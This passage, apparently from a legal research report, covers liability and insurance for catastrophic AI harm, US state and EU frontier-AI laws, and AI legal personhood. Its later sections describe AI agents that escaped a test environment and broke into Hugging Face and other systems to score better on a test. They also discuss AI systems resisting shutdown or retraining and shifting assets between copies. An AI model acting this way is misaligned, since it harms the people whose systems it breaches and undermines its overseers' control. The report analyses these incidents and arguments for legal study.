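Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents when victims cannot prove negligence, but argues that potential victims would still be worse off if the extra safety were worth less to them than the extra cost of insurance. Whether it would be worth less is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a medical chatbot and a model that could help make a pathogen. Health insurance covers most of the cost of a single poisoning, but health insurers could not pay for a pandemic that killed a million people, and the value of preventing one would be enormous. His argument therefore supports limiting compulsory insurance to catastrophes, as Trout proposes, much more than it supports rejecting it altogether.

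### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover the harms that private insurers cannot, and charge developers in advance. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a certain threshold of effective compute (computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms). He prefers this to the punitive damages Weil proposes, partly because developers would know the price before they acted.

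A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely they are. In the simplest version, the fee is the estimated harm multiplied by its estimated probability. In the example, victims could not collect $195 billion from the developer, so the fee would be $1.95 billion with the basic regime and $195 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total cost would then match society's, so it would choose the comprehensive regime.

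Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of the experts say the risk is above 1 percent, but on average they predicted that only 20 percent would, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each expert expects her honest view to be more popular than the group predicts, which makes honesty look like the best strategy.

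This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore make sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and he might ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. He would also fine companies for collusion and reward whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it worked perfectly, it would reveal only what experts believe, and they might all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

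The fee may also fail to reward precautions. Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so greater care did not reduce them. But he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same fee for equally large models. Trout mentions individualized fees at one point, so he may intend the survey to assess each developer separately. Otherwise, the fee would only discourage large training runs.

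Trout would spend the revenue on safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many supporters. In its standard form, the formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots, and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million of public money. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. This encourages developers to pay for research that also benefits their competitors.

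Some people will object to the government insuring private AI companies at all. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments have done this for vaccines and nuclear power, and questions whether public money should support private technologies that don't clearly provide public goods. Trout answers that the government is exposed to the risk anyway, because it could not credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Charging companies a fee beforehand is better than paying for the harm afterwards without having collected one, but if the fee is too low, taxpayers subsidize the risk.

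Tran also worries about harm that crosses borders. A model trained in California could cause most of its damage in countries with weak courts and little insurance, and an American fund might not compensate their citizens.

### Survivable catastrophes and extinction

Insurance can help with a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or destroys $20 billion of property, because victims and an insurer to compensate them would still exist afterwards. But the insurer has no financial reason to reduce damage beyond the policy limit, just as a developer with few assets has no financial reason to reduce damage beyond what it can pay.

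Ordinary insurance cannot cover extinction. Commercial insurance can reduce that risk only through precautions that also prevent insurable harm, because insurers have no financial reason to require any others. For example, an insurer worried about cyberattacks might require safeguards that stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, and those safeguards could also prevent a permanent loss of control. Trout expects efforts to prevent lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two risks are correlated, but nobody has measured that correlation.

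A government fee could apply directly to extinction risk because the government collects it in advance. But as Trout recognizes, neither a government nor a company could pay compensation for extinction. For that risk, the fee would be a tax rather than insurance, and its effectiveness would depend on how accurately experts estimate the risk.

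## Where have legislatures drawn the line?

The state statutes on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They leave compensation to ordinary tort law, without requiring developers to insure against a catastrophe or giving its victims a new right to sue. Some bills would have added liability for catastrophic harm, while others would have removed existing liability.

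### The California bill that included damages

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state recover damages for catastrophic AI harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
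- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough.

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care before training a model and again before releasing it, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike ordinary negligence liability, this duty could have been enforced before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, or a penalty if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety. A person who feared an attack still could not have sued under the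 bill.

If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have recovered damages, including punitive damages under the usual California test. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

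The bill also addressed two weaknesses of ordinary liability. Courts would have considered how rigorously a developer investigated and documented its risks, which might have reduced the incentive not to look for them. They could also have held affiliated companies liable if the companies had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying. But the bill did not require insurance.

### What counts as a catastrophe in SB 53

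After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This law, SB 53, replaced "mass casualties" with numbers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

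- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition brings loss of control into a statute without requiring anyone to estimate its probability. Extinction would exceed the 50-death threshold, but a gradual handover of power to AI systems would probably fall outside the definition because it is not a single incident.

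Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore covers some models that fall outside products liability because nobody has sold them.

A developer can cause a catastrophe without violating SB 53. The law penalizes developers for failing to publish or send required documents, making false statements about risk, failing to report incidents and failing to follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from the basic to the comprehensive safety regime costs the developer another $190 million. SB 53 would not require that upgrade unless the developer had promised it, and the penalty for breaking the promise would be small compared with the cost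 of the upgrade.

The penalties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. A startup could raise billions of dollars to build superintelligence and stay below that threshold because it sells nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law would not penalize it for failing to do so.

The legislature recognized part of this gap, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It deferred that legislation, but from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

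Near misses are harder to fit into SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, an event most clearly qualifies if the model deceived its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to produce such deception, and this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar event would probably depend on whether its agents had deceived the company. SB 1047 would have covered the break-in more easily because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

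### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its original threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The amended text adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

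The amendments to New York's RAISE Act lowered the casualty threshold but weakened the law in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also replaced its computing-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. As a result, a well-funded startup with no sales, which the original version could have covered, is exempt from the main duties.

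New York requires more than California in two respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The filing requirement resembles a license, though the developer only has to identify itself and its owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

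Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date, with the framework and audit duties following a year later. The firm expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard because developers will offer their models in all three.

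The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The law firm Akerman calls the bill "intentionally modest". Victims cannot sue under it. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are the enforcers.

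### Bills to protect developers

As originally proposed, California's SB 813 would have given AI developers with safety certification a defense against some legal claims. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield." CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes a version that would have presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A victim could still have won, but only by rebutting that presumption.

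The law Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 kept none of that protection. It makes an audit under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Negligence law already treats compliance with industry standards in much the same way. The wording refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so a victim could presumably use a bad result against the developer.

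The earlier bill would also have required certifiers to plan for weapons, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. The signed law mentions none of these, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law's framework as voluntary.

An Illinois bill would limit developers' liability specifically for catastrophes. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

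A careless developer could therefore owe damages for seriously injuring 99 people but nothing for injuring 100. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example would take only the precautions it needed to avoid looking reckless. If the basic regime was enough for that, the risk of catastrophe would be 1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if negligence law required the advanced regime.

SB 3444 is a clear example of a bill that would exclude catastrophic harm from liability while leaving ordinary negligence claims in place. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as still in committee on May 22, 2026.

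### Bills to expand liability

The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so developers could no longer argue that software is a service. Injured people could sue developers in federal court, and federal and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill has no threshold for capability or the number of victims, so it could apply to both a chatbot's bad advice and a catastrophe.

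Illinois's *SB3502*, a products liability bill, would hold a company that deploys an AI system liable as its developer if the company substantially changed the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and injured someone. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, goes further than ordinary products liability by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. Neither bill requires insurance or charges developers for a catastrophe that nearly happened, measures that Trout and Weil propose.

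SB 3261, a rival to SB 3444 in Illinois, treats catastrophes and ordinary injuries differently. According to *Fortune*, the bill would set up a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

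California and Illinois have prepared for federal rules. California's emergency office may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule as a substitute only if that rule also required independent audits.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that using SB 53 as the national standard would be a mistake. The group objects that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

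For victims, the most important question about a federal law might be whether it also pre-empted tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked many injury claims. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though the federal government regulated nuclear safety. If Congress adopted California's disclosure rules and pre-empted other state "requirements" for AI without protecting tort claims, victims of a catastrophe could lose the remedies that SB 53 preserves.

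### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. For the presumption to apply, the victim would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the injury. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption. The proposal did not mention superintelligence, but it did not limit these rules to weak systems.

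In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected. The revised Product Liability Directive offers help with proof similar to what the proposal would have given, but only in claims about defective products.

The EU's AI Act regulates catastrophic risk before harm occurs. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act's recitals mention weapons and loss of control, but the Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count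 as systemic.

The duty to mitigate gives European regulators more power than their counterparts in California, who mostly have to accept a developer's framework as written. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it creates no right to damages.

### Do victims of a catastrophe still have private claims?

These laws suggest that regulators handle catastrophic AI harm through disclosure, audits and public penalties, while victims of present injuries receive private damages.

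| Law or bill | Future harms named | Threshold | Who may sue or enforce | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Weapons, infrastructure attacks, serious crimes by a model, comparable harms | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | Attorney general | Both |
| SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evading control | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Attorney general | Mostly before |
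| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general | Mostly before |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general and emergency agency | Mostly before |
| SB 813, as signed | None | None | No one can require an audit under it | Voluntary, before |
| SB 3444 (bill) | Critical harms, including weapons | 100 people or $1 billion | Victims lose most claims | After |
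| AI LEAD Act (bill) | None | None | Victims and attorneys general | After |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | None | None | Victims | After |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks | 10^25 operations; no casualty figure | European Commission | Mostly before |

Much of this description fits the three state frontier statutes. It fits California's 2025 legislation particularly well, since SB 53 relies on public penalties while the state's companion chatbot law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

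None of the three statutes leaves catastrophic harm to regulators alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve existing rights and remedies, so someone whose husband dies in an AI-assisted attack can still sue for negligence. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, applies no matter how severe the harm is.

SB 53 may make some of these claims easier. Its findings state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", and the risk assessments it requires them to publish will make it harder for them to argue that a disaster was unforeseeable. California courts also presume negligence when a defendant violates a safety statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Failing to install a safeguard promised in the developer's framework might cause a catastrophe, though filing a report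 late rarely would.

SB 1047 is further evidence that legislatures have not settled on a division. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, which would have let the state recover damages for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 3444 would create a much sharper division than any enacted statute, because it would take away most victims' claims once the harm became large enough.

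## Who is liable when an AI system acts on its own?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. Before this incident, scholars who asked who should pay for an AI system's own misconduct had mostly relied on invented examples.

### The incidents

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems while the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to a powerful research model that the company used only internally. The models seem to have broken in to score better on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and that OpenAI found no malicious intent.

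Hugging Face lost control of confidential information, including credentials, and had to investigate. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company used another AI model to review more than 17,000 actions by the intruders.

OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26, and that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later.

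Fortune reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from July 7 to July 13. Their analysis therefore leaves out the weeks when OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack, and a negligence suit would be about those weeks.

Other organizations have had similar intrusions. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

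OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

### Who has gone to court

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense research. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента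 с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

His decision is a problem for Weil's proposal, which depends on the victims of small accidents going to court. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but the main victim preferred to negotiate. The prospect of a punitive award of hundreds of millions of dollars might have changed Delangue's mind, but such an award is unlikely under current law.

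A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, alleging that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. It asks the court to forbid further unauthorized access but does not seek damages. To sue under the state's unfair competition statute, LASST must have suffered an injury of its own. It was not hacked, so it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack.

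California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that LASST briefs people about dangerous technology anyway. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta has good reason to make the attack sound ordinary, because the stranger it seems, the more easily OpenAI can argue that nobody could have expected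 it.

The state is seeking court-ordered changes, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company far more.

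An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That argument would be of limited help in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did without them too. And if every lab knows that its agents may escape, none can easily argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

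No court had ruled on California's claims when the suit was reported.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Delangue changed his mind and sued for the cost of the investigation and repairs, negligence would be the natural claim, because the duty of care covers what a company does inside its own laboratory as well as what it sells. The evidence of carelessness looks strong. In addition to the missed warnings, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

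That conclusion also helps prove causation, but Hugging Face would still have to show that someone would have acted on the alert in time. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, so another alert might not have led anyone to stop the attack, though making that argument would draw attention to the company's own mistakes.

The type of loss is a bigger problem. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak lost income when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court held that they could not recover this income by suing for negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Most of Hugging Face's losses are probably also financial, such as staff time and the cost of replacing credentials. It would have a better claim if the agents had corrupted data or disabled servers, since it could argue that they had damaged its property.

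Products liability is even less promising, because it requires a sale or other distribution. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI says it was for internal use only. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but with fewer safety restrictions than usual. Hugging Face would have to argue that the version OpenAI's testers were using was the same product its customers were using.

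Herbosch would make products liability stricter by treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that the developer is liable even if it was careful. This could help a customer injured by a badly trained medical chatbot, but it would not help Hugging Face unless courts also dropped the requirement that the product be distributed.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may not cover a test of hacking skills run with reduced safeguards. The American Law Institute's 2010 version of the rule requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered no bodily injury and perhaps no property damage.

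California's computer crime law may be the best way around the economic loss problem. It lets the owner of a computer system sue for losses, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But the law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The law also makes parents liable in civil suits for hacking by their children, but it has no similar rule for AI agents.

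### Treating the agents as employees

Vicarious liability could make a company such as OpenAI pay for harm its AI agents cause, even if the company had been careful, just as employers pay for their employees' torts.

A court would first have to find that the agents had committed a tort, although software has no legal duties to violate. It could ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable. OpenAI's point that the agents meant no harm would not rule out a tort, because many intentional torts do not require malice. For example, a man who takes his neighbor's car without permission intends to take it, even if he plans to return it.

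The evidence about what the agents were doing is unusually direct. METR found that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", according to a LASST quotation reported in Bot Mutiny. A model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acts, but emails have the same weakness, and courts still use them to infer human intentions.

Even a human intruder might not owe damages under the common law. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove more than the agents' presence in its systems.

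The court would also have to decide whether the agents acted within the scope of their job. An employer can be liable for an act it has forbidden if the employee was trying to serve the employer's purposes. The agents were working on a task OpenAI had given them, so a court might well find that they acted within the scope of their job, even though the attack was outside the scope of the test.

Ramakrishnan argues against vicarious liability. One of the main problems with vicarious liability is that if an agent was merely careless, the court would need to know how a reasonable AI system behaves. A human standard would be too lenient for a system that reads a thousand pages without getting tired, and too strict for one that has never handled a physical object. Comparing the system with other AI systems would excuse an error that all of them make. The Hugging Face case avoids this problem because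 a break-in is wrong however skilled the intruder is.

Vicarious liability also may not cover the developer's own mistakes. If a thief steals a carelessly guarded model and orders it to attack a hospital, the model is working for the thief. The developer's poor security is grounds for an ordinary negligence claim.

### Two repairs to negligence law

Ramakrishnan would rather amend negligence law than replace it. His first change concerns which types of loss people can recover. He proposes that courts require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A customer cheated by an automated sales agent could then recover her savings from a careless developer.

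This would help Hugging Face, because unauthorized access to computers is a crime when humans do it. But Ramakrishnan words the duty as one about "releasing" agents, and OpenAI had not released its research model, so a court would have to extend the duty to internal testing. He would presumably welcome that, since he sees it as an advantage of negligence law that it covers risky internal deployments.

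The second repair would make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents. In the classic example, a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and the man could not have known what had gone wrong inside. Ramakrishnan would allow the same inference when an AI model has clearly malfunctioned.

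He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violates society's clear expectations about safety, or whether it contradicts the developer's specific intentions. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of products liability.

The July attack seems to meet all three definitions. OpenAI says its models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which comes close to admitting that the attack met the third. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test environment rather than the model, but OpenAI controlled both, so which one failed makes little difference to Hugging Face.

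Hugging Face may not need the inference, since OpenAI has published a 37-page report on its own failures. Ramakrishnan concedes that victims of egregious malfunctions will usually find enough evidence without the inference, but he worries that the cost of finding it lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some of them from suing. The inference would therefore be more useful to a family suing over a chatbot's encouragement of suicide, or to the victim of a company that publishes nothing.

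Companies might publish less in future because LASST took much of its account from the reports by OpenAI and METR. That supports Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages investigation. OpenAI did publish its report, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it allegedly caused. The law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability in a California court by saying that the agents, not the company, hacked Hugging Face.

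The statute removes one defense but doesn't create a new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove everything the underlying law requires. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care and that the attack was unforeseeable, even though much of its evidence would concern what the agents did on their own.

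The difference matters most for LASST, which has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly to win under the computer crime law. If OpenAI answers that it didn't know what its agents were doing, LASST will argue that AB 316 forbids this defense, and OpenAI will reply that it is denying that LASST has proved its case. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, because AB 316 bars a defense and does not treat an agent's knowledge as the company's. A court might still find that OpenAI knew enough, since it had seen earlier escapes and continued testing.

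AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents did not attack LASST, and the legislature probably did not have a nonprofit's staff time in mind. The statute would fit a suit by Hugging Face much better.

Users, like developers, can lose the defense that the AI system acted on its own. If a hospital gives an agent access to its equipment and the agent injures a patient, neither the hospital nor the developer can simply blame the agent, though each can still blame the other.

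### The AI system as defendant

All these rules assign responsibility to a person or company. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study an alternative, which was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The request also covered other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

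In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They wrote that the idea overestimated what robots could do and relied on a picture of them distorted by science fiction. They also argued that no existing form of legal personality fits a robot. A robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, such as a right to dignity. The status of a company would not work either, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

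The experts' first objection has become less convincing over time. The second remains more persuasive, although a legislature could give a new legal status any rights and duties it chose. The Commission's expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that electronic persons were unnecessary, because existing people and companies could and should be responsible for the harm. The Parliament itself abandoned the idea in an October 2020 resolution.

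In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that very capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, because this would make humans safer. They are concerned with systems that are as capable as humans and pursue goals humans do not share. Humans would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system would have a reason to prevent them.

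They describe the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to a fight. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The system faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

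Now suppose the system can own property and make contracts that courts will enforce, and that years of trade would be worth another 4 to each side. Peace is then worth 7 to each side, more than the 5 either would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein emphasize small, repeated transactions, which would let each side test the other before risking much.

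They don't think protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would have much effect on this conflict. Contract and property rights would give a system a continuing stake in peace. These rights would also bring duties, because few people would make a contract with a party they could not sue for breaking it.

Trade deters an AI system from attacking humans only if they can offer something it could not get more easily by force or produce for itself. Humans seem likely to have something like that to offer a system roughly as capable as they are. This is doubtful for a vastly more capable system, so the argument that trade would prevent an attack is weakest for the systems people fear most.

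### Money, motives and identity

Suing an AI system would compensate a victim only if the system had money to pay. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack had owned $10,000, together they would have had about $7 million, a small fraction of the $100 million worth of computing power that Delangue requested. A developer could also give its riskiest work to agents with almost no assets. The Commission's expert group warned that electronic persons would in effect cap liability unless victims could also pursue the people behind them. A legislature could require each agent to carry insurance, but it could instead require the developer to carry it, without making the agent a legal person.

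For liability to deter an AI system, the system must also have a reason to avoid paying damages. Companies have one because their owners want profits. An agent that exists for a few hours to complete a test has no use for money afterwards, so the threat of damages would give it no reason to behave. Developers could build agents with lasting goals that depend on keeping their property. Such agents would be easier to deter, but they would also have more reason to resist being shut down, which is one of the dangers people worry about with advanced AI.

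The hardest problem may be deciding whom to sue. The agents in the July attack ran on a few models, so the defendant could be each agent, a model, or the whole group. A developer can also copy, retrain or delete a model long before a court reaches a judgment. If courts treated every copy as a separate person, an agent could move its money to a fresh copy and leave the victims with nothing. But if all copies counted as one person, an agent helping a patient in Ohio might lose its assets because of another copy's break-in in California.

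The European Parliament proposed a public register of robots to deal with part of this problem. A robot with a physical body is easier to register than software that can run in thousands of places at once.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. For example, a statute could forbid an agent to break into computers without allowing it to own property or sue anyone.

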